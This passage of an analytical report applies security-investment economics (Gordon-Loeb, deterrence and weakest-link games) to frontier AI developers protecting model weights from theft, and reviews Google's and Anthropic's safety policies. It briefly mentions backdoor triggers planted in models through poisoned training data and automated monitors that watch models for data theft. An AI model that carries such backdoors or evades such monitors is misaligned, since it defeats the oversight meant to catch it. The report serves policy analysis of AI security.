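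The stronger statement fails because the firm was spending nothing, far less than 37% of its own expected loss. Its private loss was at the threshold above which spending becomes worthwhile, so even a small external loss has a large effect. If the external loss is only a tenth as large, the best spending rises by $4,881, which is 49% of the expected external loss. With this breach function, that percentage can approach but not exceed 50%.

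In the paper's example with a ratio of 1, the increase is 26% of the expected external loss, so the statement holds in that case. The error is modest, but it matters most when a developer has little of its own to lose, as when a state steals the weights secretly. A regulator who relied on the abstract could then ask for too little security spending.

### What carries over to model weights

The direction of the result holds for model weights under fairly weak assumptions. Gordon and Loeb proved that the optimal level of spending rises with the loss for any breach function that meets their conditions. A developer that ignores a positive external loss will therefore spend too little, unless even the total loss is too small to justify any spending. The gap widens as the externality ratio grows. The dollar figures and percentages can't be applied to weights, because nobody has measured the ratio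 or the breach function for a frontier developer.

The ratio depends on who steals the weights. If a state steals them and the developer loses nothing, the ratio has no upper limit, and in the model the developer has no reason to spend anything on preventing that theft. If the gains to a commercial rival and its customers offset some of the developer's loss, the ratio is negative, and by the same formulas the developer spends too much. Averaging the ratio over all possible thieves makes sense only if the same defences work equally well against each of them.

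The breach function may be harder to estimate because researchers know of so few cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Failed attempts would be just as informative, but companies have little reason to publish them.

Data from ordinary corporate security don't help much either. Willemson saw no reason to assume that Gordon and Loeb's functions described any real situation. Willemson's follow-up paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses the only evidence then available, a study by Tanaka and Matsuura of email viruses in Japan. The data fit Gordon and Loeb's second family better than the first, but Willemson considered the support remote, since some other function might fit even better. The second family also gives the smaller shortfalls in the calculations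 above.

More recent work has had little more data. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) used breach-function values that earlier researchers had fitted to synthetic data. It also assumed about 60 attacks a year, for lack of reliable estimates for a single organisation.

Their paper addresses another limitation of the original model, that it covers only one decision at one moment. In their version, attacks come in bursts and defences become obsolete, so the company has to keep spending. They found that the company does better by adjusting its spending as attacks arrive than by spending at any constant rate. The loss from stolen weights also changes over time. A leading model can be outdated within months, so the case for guarding any one set of weights weakens quickly, though by then the developer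 usually has a newer set to protect.

The original model also has no competitors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) points out that Gordon and Loeb's results don't relate the best level of spending to the characteristics of the market. We can't tell from them whether a race between developers makes the shortfall larger or smaller. Gordon and Loeb also left out conflicts inside the company, such as a security chief who wants a larger budget than senior management will approve.

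Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or potentially catastrophic losses. They assume a risk-neutral firm, which considers a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion equally bad because the average loss is the same. Most people would pay extra to avoid the second, and Gordon and Loeb noted that the best level of spending rises with such risk aversion. If a theft carries a small chance of disaster for the public, their formulas probably understate what society should spend on preventing it. The formulas also use a fixed probability of attack, whereas an intelligence agency that finds one route blocked can look for another.

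## What changes when the thief is a state and protection comes in steps?

Gordon and Loeb's model assumes that each extra dollar buys some security and that the thief never changes plans. Neither assumption fits the theft of weights by a state very well, because some defences do little until they are complete, and an intelligence agency can look at the defences before it decides how hard to try. Either difference can lead a developer that would otherwise have underspent moderately to buy no extra protection at all.

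### Targets too exposed to be worth protecting

With Gordon and Loeb's second breach function, S = v^(αz + 1), a firm can do best to leave a very vulnerable target alone. The first dollar avoids a loss of

−α · v · ln(v) · L,

and the firm buys security only if that comes to more than a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb found that, for a private loss of $400,000 and an α of 0.00001, spending on security pays only if the starting chance of theft, v, is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the target is already safe enough, and above it security costs too much for what it achieves. The table applies their formula to one firm inside the range and one above it.

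| | Starting chance of theft 64% | Starting chance of theft 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Private loss avoided by the first dollar | $1.14 | $0.19 |
| Cost of halving the chance of theft | About $155,000 | About $1.35 million |
| Best private spending | About $29,850 | Zero |
| Best spending for society, externality ratio 3 | About $340,500 | Zero |
| Best spending for society, externality ratio 10 | About $567,100 | About $1.49 million |

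At 95%, spending nothing is also best for society unless the total loss exceeds about 5.1 times the private loss. Above that point, the best amount rises quickly. With an externality ratio of 10, spending $1.49 million would make society as a whole about $743,000 better off, but the firm would still spend nothing.

Gordon and Loeb's example of a target like this is a company's plan to sell one of its divisions. So many employees and business contacts may know about the plan that watching them all would cost too much. Weights that hundreds of employees can copy from ordinary machines might be in the same position. But the result depends on the formula. With the simplest version of their first breach function, v/(αz + 1), the same firm would spend about $94,900 at a 95% chance of theft, more than it would at 64%. Nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth for weights.

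### Defences that work only when complete

Suppose a thief can reach the weights by ten routes, tries them all and has an even chance of success on each. The chance of theft is 99.9%. Closing five routes lowers it only to 97%, and closing eight lowers it to 75%, so most of the benefit comes from closing the last two. In practice some unknown flaws would remain, and they would get harder to find, so the returns would eventually diminish. A graph of the chance of theft against spending would be flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

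With an S-shaped curve like this, a developer looking for the best amount to spend has to compare whole programmes rather than ask whether the next dollar pays for itself. The first dollar achieves almost nothing, so a developer deciding dollar by dollar would stop at zero even if a complete programme were well worth buying. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier work on such curves and reports that the best spending can jump when vulnerability changes slightly, and that it can exceed 37% of the expected loss.

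Fixed costs have a similar effect. Gordon and Loeb accepted that security often comes in lumps, but thought a smooth curve was a reasonable approximation because firms can usually split up their spending and resell equipment. They derived their ceiling for a firm that already has basic security and pays no fixed cost for new measures. In the earlier example with the first breach function, the firm made a net gain of $36,000 by spending $60,000. If it first had to pay $50,000 for a secure building, it would spend nothing. With an external loss equal to the private loss, society would gain about $159,000 from the right amount of security, which is more than the building costs. The firm's shortfall would rise from 52% to 100%.

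Suppose a $3 billion package of isolated buildings, special hardware and staff vetting cuts the chance of theft from 0.8 to 0.2. Half the package would not reduce the chance at all, because the thief would exploit whatever protection was missing. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion.

The package lowers the chance of theft by 0.6, which is worth $1.2 billion to the developer (0.6 × $2 billion) and $13.2 billion to everyone together (0.6 × $22 billion). It costs $3 billion, so the developer would lose $1.8 billion by buying it, even though the benefit to society is more than four times the cost. Better information about the risk wouldn't change the developer's mind, because the package would save it only $2 billion even if theft were certain and the package were sure to prevent it.

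Steps can also remove underinvestment, because with a single step a developer spends either the amount that is best for society or nothing. If the private loss were $5.1 billion, the package would save the developer $3.06 billion, so the developer would buy it even while ignoring everyone else's losses. If the private loss were $4.9 billion, the developer would buy nothing.

As spending rises, protection for weights probably improves partly in steps and partly gradually. RAND warns that heavy spending on one defence doesn't make up for a gap in another, which suggests that the steps matter. But some cheap measures, such as a second login factor, clearly help on their own.

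### Thieves who weigh the cost

Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, add a thief who reacts, adapting a Cold War model of weapons deployment. The defender moves first and reduces the chance, s, that a single attempt succeeds. The thief sees s and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs c, and a successful theft is worth G. The thief makes no attempt at all if

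s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G).

When an attempt costs little compared with the prize, the right-hand side is close to c/G. Ebel and Mitra use the term "price of deterrence" for the spending needed to lower s to this level.

In one of their examples, with the units read as millions of dollars, each attempt costs the thief $1 million and has a 75% chance of success if the defender spends nothing. A theft would cost the defender $10 million and gain the thief the same amount. Under Gordon and Loeb's older formula, the defender would spend about $1.7 million, which lowers the chance of success per attempt to 27%. The thief responds by making between three and four attempts instead of about two, and succeeds with a probability of 69%. The defender's spending and expected loss then total about $8.6 million. The defender would be better off spending $6.9 million, about four times as much as under the formula,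 because the thief then wouldn't try.

A state may gain far more from a theft than the developer loses. The next table recalculates the example with a $100 million gain for the thief and an added external loss of $100 million.

| | Thief gains $10 million | Thief gains $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per attempt at which the thief gives up | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Price of deterrence | $6.9 million | $74.4 million |
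| Best choice for a developer that loses $10 million | Pay for deterrence | Spend nothing |
| Best choice for society, which loses $110 million | Pay for deterrence | Pay for deterrence |

The developer protects the public out of self-interest when it faces the thief with less to gain. Deterring the thief with more to gain costs seven times what the developer itself would lose, and cheaper measures only make that thief try more often. A secret theft by an intelligence agency looks like the second case.

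Cheaper attacks can have the same effect. If an attempt in the original example cost $500,000 instead of $1 million, the price of deterrence would rise to $14.4 million, and the developer would go from paying for full deterrence to spending nothing.

AI may be making attacks cheaper in this way. Lohn's (2026) testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models to attack real targets. The techniques were ordinary, but the system could try many approaches. Lohn argues that layered defence breaks down against an AI attacker that keeps probing and learns its weaknesses. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the thief learns nothing from a failed attempt, so the model may understate the cost of deterrence. In April Lohn still considered a large boost to China's hacking ability more hypothetical than real, and noted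 that AI can also help defenders find default passwords and install software fixes faster.

Deterrence also depends on what the thief knows about the defences. A state that can't tell how good they are may keep trying to steal the weights long after trying has stopped being worthwhile, and developers have good reason to keep the details secret.

### What a stolen model is worth to a state

A state that could train an equally good model for $2 billion has little reason to value a stolen one at much more than that. Brundage therefore wants stealing weights to cost far more than recreating them, and compares this with nuclear weapons, which are so well guarded that a country does better to build its own. Suppose each attempt at theft costs $1 billion, the reported cost of Stuxnet. By Ebel and Mitra's formula, a state that values the weights at $2 billion gives up once its chance of success per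 attempt falls to 39%, a fairly modest goal for the defender.

The training cost is a poor guide to how much a model is worth to a state that can't train it, perhaps because it lacks the chips, or can't wait. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on the same problem, cites the F-35 fighter as an example of what a motivated state will try to steal. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone. A state that valued a model that highly would pay $1 billion per attempt as long as its chance of success was above about 2%.

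Lohn thinks China's reasons for stealing American AI are mixed but growing. Chinese companies mostly compete by offering free models that are good enough for many uses, so they gain less from stealing the very best model. Stolen weights are also less valuable to the government, which blocks American AI services and distrusts technology that a foreign supplier could cut off or tamper with. It might also worry about hidden triggers in a stolen model, since researchers have planted such triggers with as few as 250 documents in the training data.

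A model's hacking ability raises the value of stealing it. Lohn notes that China would have to steal a restricted model such as Mythos even to learn what it could do. The developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. A thief who broke in for the weights could take those lists too, and their value doesn't depend on the cost of training a model.

### Rare losses and defences that last

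Gordon and Loeb admitted that there is no simple way to find the probability of an attack or of its success, and that very large losses are especially hard to estimate. Suppose a theft could do $300 billion of damage. A $3 billion package that prevents it just pays for itself if the annual chance of theft is 1%, but returns only a tenth of its cost if the chance is 0.1%. We couldn't tell which chance is right from thirty company-years without a theft, because that record has a probability of 74% in the first case and 97% in the second. The record is even less informative if some thefts stay secret.

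When protection improves smoothly with spending, a wrong estimate of the loss often adds little to a firm's total cost. If the firm that should spend $60,000 thinks its loss is twice as large as it is, it spends $126,274, but its total cost rises by only about 9%. When protection comes in steps, a small error can determine whether the developer buys the whole package or nothing.

The best amount of security also depends on how long the defences last. The standard model covers a single period, so in effect it treats everything the firm buys as worthless by the end. Krutilla and colleagues instead treat security as an asset that wears out gradually. If the firm could earn a return of r elsewhere, and a share δ of the asset wears out each year, owning security worth K costs (r + δ)K a year. The standard model is the special case in which r + δ equals 1. Krutilla and colleagues suggest that 0.13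 to 0.53 is more typical, though they offer this range only as an illustration. In their example, the best stock of security is then about two to six times as large as in the standard model, and it prevents 59% to 84% of the possible loss instead of 37%.

This can reverse the developer's decision in the $3 billion example. Suppose the developer must protect a new model every year and the probabilities and losses stay the same. If r + δ is 0.3, the package costs $900 million a year and saves the developer $1.2 billion, so the developer buys it without outside pressure. If r + δ is 0.5, the package costs $1.5 billion a year and the developer buys nothing. Buildings last for decades, but Krutilla and colleagues warn that security software becomes obsolete as threats change, at a rate nobody can predict. Rapidly improving AI attackers would raise that rate.

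### Why a small push may change nothing

On a smooth curve, a firm that already spends something on security will spend a little more if a government pays a small part of the cost. A firm that spends nothing may still spend nothing. The firm with a 95% chance of theft saves only 19 cents with its first dollar of security, so it wouldn't spend that dollar unless the government covered more than 80% of it.

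In the one-off version of the $3 billion example, the package costs $1.8 billion more than it saves the developer. A $1 billion grant towards the package would leave the developer paying $2 billion for a benefit of $1.2 billion, so it would turn the grant down. A $1.4 billion fine after a theft wouldn't work either, because it would raise the private loss to $3.4 billion and the package would then save the developer $2.04 billion, still well below the $3 billion price. The developer would rather risk the fine, at an expected cost of $1.12 billion, and the weights would be no safer.

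The grant and the fine work when combined, because the package then costs the developer $2 billion and saves it $2.04 billion. A government that tried them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was useful. Paying for half the package and stopping there would be the worst option, because it would cost $1.5 billion and protect nothing.

A subsidy can also keep firms at a low level of protection. Kanai and Matsuura's *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* models a planned Japanese scheme that rates companies' security from three to five stars. In the model, a higher rating brings a firm customers as well as safety, so firms either spend exactly enough to earn a rating or stay out of the scheme. In the basic simulation, three stars cost 60,000 and four cost 75,000, and firms move up to four stars once about two thirds of the market has adopted the scheme.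 Cutting the price of three stars to 50,000 to encourage firms to join raised the extra cost of the fourth star from 15,000 to 25,000, and firms never moved up.

The steps in that scheme come from customers' demands, not from defences that fail when incomplete, and the figures are not estimates for any real company. Kanai and Matsuura also caution that their simulation treats a cheaper rating as weaker protection. A real subsidy lowers the firm's bill without weakening its protection, so they expect real subsidies to work better. A government could avoid widening the gap by paying the same amount to firms that go straight to four stars.

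## How does one developer's security depend on what its rivals do?

A thief who wants a model of a certain ability can steal one from any developer that has it. If four developers have models that are equally good at breaking into computers, three of them could guard their weights perfectly and the thief could still steal from the fourth. So whether strong protection is worthwhile, to a developer or to the public, depends partly on what the other developers do.

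### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on 1983 work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, studies three ways in which people's efforts can combine to protect them all. People fortifying a city could face any of the three. In what Varian calls the total effort case, the city's safety depends on the sum of everyone's work. In the weakest link case, it depends on the lowest stretch of the wall, because attackers will come over there. In the best shot case, there are several walls and only the highest one matters.

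In Varian's model, when security depends on total effort or the best shot, the person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work and the others free-ride. When security depends on the weakest link, nobody can free-ride, because anyone who does less than the others reduces their own protection too. But nobody gains from doing more than whoever does the least.

Suppose each unit of security effort costs a developer c, and a theft from any developer costs every developer v. Let P(x) be the probability that no theft happens when the least protected developer makes effort x, and P′(x) the change in that probability per extra unit. Each developer will match the lowest effort among the others, up to the point where

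v · P′(x) = c.

Any level of effort from zero up to that point is an equilibrium if all developers share it, meaning that none gains by changing its own effort alone. If the developers differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the upper limit. Varian concludes that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties with different costs join it. A new frontier developer with little reason to spend on security could therefore lower everyone's protection.

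Varian also proved that identical parties who reach the highest equilibrium spend the right amount, however many of them there are, but in his model a failure harms only those parties. If a failure also harms others, the best spending level for society is where v · P′(x) equals c/(1 + γ), with γ as the externality ratio. The same condition applies to a single developer in Gordon and Loeb's model. Weakest-link protection therefore does not add to the shortfall if the developers reach the highest equilibrium. If they settle on a lower one, they spend less than even their own interests would justify.

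People may be fairly good at avoiding the low equilibria. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found that people free rode least under weakest-link rules and most under best-shot rules. Their participants moved one after another, which probably helped. In Varian's model, only the highest equilibrium remains when the second player can see what the first has done. AI developers can't see each other's security nearly as well.

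### Which case fits AI developers?

When several developers have similar models, the weakest-link model best describes the harm a thief could do to the public, though only approximately, since a thief may fail against the worst-protected developer or succeed against the best-protected one. The $3 billion package in the earlier example cut the chance of theft from 0.8 to 0.2. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, a thief tries to steal both, and a second theft adds nothing to the external loss of $20 billion.

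| Who buys the package | Chance that the thief gets at least one model | Expected external loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither developer | 96% | $19.2 billion |
| One developer | 84% | $16.8 billion |
| Both developers | 36% | $7.2 billion |

The first package saves the public $2.4 billion and the second saves it $9.6 billion. If the first developer were the only one with such a model, its package would save the public $12 billion, so an unprotected rival removes four fifths of that benefit. The first package also saves its buyer $1.2 billion, so its total benefit slightly exceeds its cost even if the second developer never buys one.

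Research on new defences is closer to a best-shot problem, in which the best single effort determines the outcome for everyone. If one company invented the tamper-resistant module that RAND asked for, every developer could use it, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay for the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the most free riding in best-shot problems.

The weakest-link argument stops applying when one developer is well ahead, because a thief who wants an ability that only one model has must steal that model, however secure the others are. It also stops applying once anyone can download a similar model.

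### How a rival's exposure lowers the value of protection

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) showed that one firm's poor security can make another firm's spending on security less worthwhile. Its main example is airlines, which can screen their own passengers' bags but also carry bags from connecting flights. A more general treatment, *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004), describes the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. Terrorists checked in a bag containing a bomb with an airline in Malta that had minimal security. The bomb passed through Frankfurt and London without inspection and destroyed a Pan Am flight over Scotland.

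In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, a bomb costs an airline 1,000, and screening bags costs 95. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb at check-in. Whether or not it screens, it has a 20% chance of receiving a bomb from the other airline if that airline doesn't screen. Screening reduces an airline's expected loss by 100 if the other airline screens, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't screen, the reduction is only 80, because in a fifth of cases the other airline's bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and pay 95 each, and one in which neither does and each faces an expected loss of 280.

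With ten airlines, screening is still worth about 82 to an airline when none of the others screen, since a dangerous bag can reach only one of them. The incentive to protect is weaker in computer networks, because a single infected machine can infect all the others. With ten machines and the same probabilities, protecting one machine is worth only about 13 under Kunreuther and Heal's formula when the other nine are unprotected, and this value falls towards zero as the network grows.

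Developers' commercial losses are closer to the computer network example than to the airline one. A thief who sells access to a stolen model competes with every developer that sells a similar one. Suppose a developer could remove a 10% chance of a theft that would cost it $120 million in sales. Doing so is worth $12 million if its rivals are secure, but only $6 million if there is a 50% chance that a similar model will leak from a rival and take the same sales. The cost of repairs doesn't depend on rivals in this way, because a developer pays for them only after a theft from its own systems.

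### A game between two developers

Most of the harm from a theft may fall on people other than the two developers. Suppose strong protection costs a developer 5 and reduces its own expected loss by 2. It also prevents an expected harm of 20 to others, but only if both developers adopt it. The table shows each party's gain or loss compared with no protection.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Everyone else | Total |
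|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A protects | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Only B protects | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Both protect | −3 | −3 | +20 | +14 |

Neither developer will protect its weights, because each is better off by 3 without protection whatever the other does. A promise to protect if the other does wouldn't help, because each would lose 3 by keeping it. A binding agreement would benefit only the public, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of failed cooperation, it would benefit both players.

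Now suppose each developer had to bear 5 of the external harm, perhaps because it would have to pay damages. If both protected, each would gain 2 and everyone else would gain 10. A developer that protected alone would still lose 3. Both protecting is now an equilibrium, but so is neither protecting. A conditional promise can now work, since each developer wants to keep it if the other does. Any share of the harm above 3 would be enough to make both protecting an equilibrium.

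The developers also have to trust each other. If A bears 5 of the harm, it can expect to gain from protecting its weights only if it is more than 60% sure that B will protect its own. With four developers who each bear 5, A must be about 84% sure of each of the other three, assuming that they decide independently. With two developers, coordination is easier if one can protect its weights first and prove it, because the other then gains 2 by following.

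Joint protection also becomes less worthwhile as the number of developers grows. Each developer adds a net cost of 3, while the harm avoided stays at 20. Joint protection is still worthwhile for society with six developers, but with seven the total cost of 21 exceeds the benefit.

Heal and Kunreuther looked for the smallest group whose decision to invest would lead everyone else to follow. In the airline example, if screening cost 90, their formulas imply that five of the ten airlines would be enough, since each airline that screens makes screening more valuable to the rest. In the game above, the value of protection does not grow gradually in this way. With four developers, three would have to protect their weights before the fourth gained anything by joining them, so a government that persuaded only two would not yet have achieved anything.

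### When better security sends the thief elsewhere

A developer's security can also harm its rivals. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar who picks one of ten identical houses, so each has a 10% chance of being burgled. If one owner puts up an alarm sign, the chance for each of the other nine rises to about 11%. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, notes that people may take precautions partly to divert thieves to others. Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, found that when an attacker can choose where to strike, each member of a network has an extra incentive to overspend on security.

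Suppose a state is going to steal one of two equally good models, and the theft will cost the victim 12. A developer can pay 5 to make its model visibly harder to steal than its rival's, though not hard enough to stop this thief. If neither pays, each has an expected loss of 6. If only one pays, the thief goes to its rival, and the developer that paid avoids that expected loss. The rival now faces a certain theft, so it pays too, which brings its chance of theft back to 50% and cuts its expected loss by 6. The thief still steals one model, and the developers have wasted 10 between them.

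The race can also benefit the public. Suppose the measures stop half of all thefts once both developers have them. With an external harm of 20, the total cost of a theft is 32, so the measures save 16 for a price of 10. Each developer still pays mainly to avoid being the easier target, but in this case diversion offsets some of the underinvestment that the external loss causes.

When one developer's security diverts a thief to a rival, the harm also depends on which model the thief steals instead. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that diverting criminals to other targets can be useful, because the people whom a crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions. If the developer of the most dangerous model has the best security, a thief may settle for a less dangerous one. But developers choose precautions based on what they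 themselves would lose, and the most commercially valuable model isn't necessarily the one that could do the most public harm.

Hidden protection has the opposite effect to a visible alarm. Kunreuther and Heal mention LoJack, a concealed device for finding stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it deters them from stealing any car. Kunreuther and Heal cite an estimate that buyers get less than a tenth of the total benefit. In *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams model attackers who know how vulnerable targets are on average but can't tell them apart. In their model, each firm's spending makes attacks on all firms less profitable, so firms underinvest even if a break-in at one does no direct harm to the others.

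| Situation | Likely effect on a developer's own spending |
|---|---|
| The thief needs one model and can see who is least protected | Too high on visible measures, if a theft from a rival costs the developer little |
| The thief needs one model, and a leak from any developer hurts them all | Too low |
| The thief can't tell the developers apart | Too low, because each developer's security deters attacks on the others |
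| The thief wants every developer's model | No diversion; too low if there is an external loss |
| One developer is well ahead | Rivals' security matters little; too low if there is an external loss |

Criminals and commercial spies look for easy targets, so they are probably the thieves most likely to turn to a rival when one developer improves its security. They also give developers the most self-interested reason to spend on security. An intelligence agency with the budget for an SL5 operation can afford to attack several developers and may want all their models, so better security at one is less likely to divert it to another. Developers therefore probably have a stronger incentive to underspend on protection against states.

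### What Google and Anthropic promise

Both companies have published policies that tie some of their security to what others do. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls the safety and security of frontier models a "global public good". Google recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous ability but considers the recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, Google recommends RAND's SL2 plus extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends SL4, which it says the whole field must adopt.

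Google can also accept a lower level of security than it recommends, for example if its security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. This resembles Varian's weakest-link model, where each party's best response is to match the others. But if every developer followed such a rule, any common level of security would satisfy it, including a very low one. Google doesn't say whether it would compare itself with its best or worst protected rivals. It does say that its actual security may often exceed the levels it recommends.

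Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, cites a collective action problem, meaning that an outcome everyone would prefer requires many parties to act together. Anthropic argues that if one company paused to improve its safety measures while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It includes security at roughly SL4 only in the industry recommendations, for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons and models that could automate research. For models that could automate research, Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research projects but no promise to reach SL4.

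Anthropic also makes commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as needed until it has one or loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary.
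- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment applies when a thief has no similar model to steal instead. The second is the conditional promise from the two-developer game. Neither applies in a close race in which one competitor is careless. The third may still lead Anthropic to adopt some safeguards in such a race, but nothing in the list requires the company to reach SL4.

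### A correct argument or an excuse?

On the favourable reading, the companies have understood the problem. A developer that protects its weights alone may pay the full cost, and perhaps fall behind, while the public gains little. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's review of the February 2026 version that introduced the change, agrees that the collective action problem is real. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit this than to keep a commitment that the company would not honour. The older policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also kept the protections it already had.

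The less favourable reading is that the companies have found a justification for doing less. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from a high level of future protection that it could lower if others did less. Now it starts from a lower level and promises to go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules can lead to the same result when companies know what the others are doing, but when they are unsure, the new rule favours less protection than the old one. Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, many modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. They add that a company that believes in the collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

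The weakest-link argument holds for harm that a thief could do equally well with a rival's model, but it doesn't justify weak security for a model that is ahead in a dangerous skill. For example, anyone would soon be able to download Kimi K3, but the best American models were far better at hacking, so its availability was a poor reason to guard them less carefully. Even when two models are equally dangerous, the argument implies only that protecting one is worth less. In the $3 billion example, protection was still barely worth its cost to society.

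Google's wording refers to models with "similar capabilities", which allows for the difference between a leader and its rivals. But Google decides for itself which models are similar and how well their owners protect them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April version, criticises that version's reliance on internal judgment and limited accountability to outsiders. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own conditions apply. If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers already impose, it must publish what it knows about how its competitors' safeguards compare with its own. If that argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision. Google's framework does not require it to publish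 a similar comparison.

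## What does strong security cost a developer in a competitive market?

The $3 billion package in the earlier examples required only money. In a race, security also slows a developer's research and delays its products, and Brundage thinks this lost time is a greater burden than the money spent on staff and equipment.

### Money and time

Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 gives a rough idea of both costs. In April, its security team led a company-wide effort to harden its systems, and this work took priority over research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

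If each of those engineers costs $1 million a year and spent three months on the work, their time cost $37.5 million. That is about five hours of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year, as Anthropic did by August. If the pause in new features cut revenue by 1% for one quarter, the lost revenue was more than four times the cost of the engineers' time.

Monitoring adds to the direct costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's models for data theft, among other things. OpenAI estimated that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the activity they watch. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that this would reduce OpenAI's profit margins, since the company doesn't plan to pass the cost directly to customers.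 The 20% applies only to monitored work, so if that work used 30% of a developer's computing power, the monitors would add 6% to its computing bill.

Direct costs become significant near the top of RAND's scale. Nevo estimated that SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, although some of that would presumably pay for data centres the developer needs anyway.

The cost of lost speed is harder to estimate because it comes from many small obstacles. Restricting access to the weights limits what some employees can contribute. Compartmentalizing information among researchers means fewer people look at each problem. Researchers on an isolated network can't simply download a new software tool, and vetting suppliers adds further delays.

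Employees may also leave. Brundage notes that people already complain about having to use a company phone or a second login factor, and that a company can't impose a measure so annoying that its researchers join a competitor. Some traditional methods would do more harm than slowing the work. Requiring a security clearance, for example, would exclude many of the foreign citizens on whom American developers depend. Brundage calls the cost of such measures potentially infinite, because they could destroy the advantage they are meant to protect.

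All of this is based on experience, not measurement. Brundage gives no figures for the slowdown, apart from a hypothetical 50% that no company would accept, and adds that most measures slow a company far less than that. Better tools can also reduce the slowdown. Almost nobody, even among researchers, needs direct access to the weights, so well-designed software could let staff question a model and train it further without being able to copy it. Single sign-on, which replaces many passwords with one login, made companies more secure and their staff's work easier.

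A reputation for caution might even attract staff. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors took an interest in it after a few candidates told them this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in. An isolated network also seems unlikely to attract many engineers.

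### The spending rule with time included

In Gordon and Loeb's model, the last dollar of security has to avoid only a dollar of the developer's own expected loss. If security also slows the developer down, that dollar has to pay for the lost lead as well. Let T be the number of weeks of lead that the developer gives up and W what a week of lead is worth to it. The developer then stops where

−S′ · L_P = 1 + W · T′,

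with T′ standing for the weeks of lead lost per extra dollar of security. In words, it adds security until the private loss avoided equals the direct cost plus the value of the lead given up.

Even a modest slowdown can greatly reduce how much a firm spends on security. The firm in the standard example spent $60,000 when the only cost of security was money. If each dollar spent on security also reduced the value of its lead by a dollar, it would spend about $13,100. If the reduction were $1.56 per dollar, it would spend nothing.

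Losing weeks to security work can hurt a developer more than it hurts society. If the developer falls behind and its customers move to a rival with an equally good model, most of the developer's loss is the rival's gain. The developer still counts the whole loss, so it buys too little security even if theft would harm no one else. But if the company or country that takes the lead is careless or hostile, the public may care more about the lead than the developer does, and a slow but secure developer could be worse for everyone than a faster one.

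### What five weeks are worth

If a security control slows research by 10% for a year, the developer does 46.8 weeks of work in 52 weeks and ends the year about five weeks behind where it would have been.

The value of those weeks depends on how close the nearest rival is. Suppose the first company to release the next generation of models wins $1 billion in extra contracts. The rival's release is equally likely to come on any date from ten weeks before its expected date to ten weeks after. The control costs $20 million directly and cuts the chance of theft during the year from 30% to 10%. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion, so the control saves it $200 million on average.

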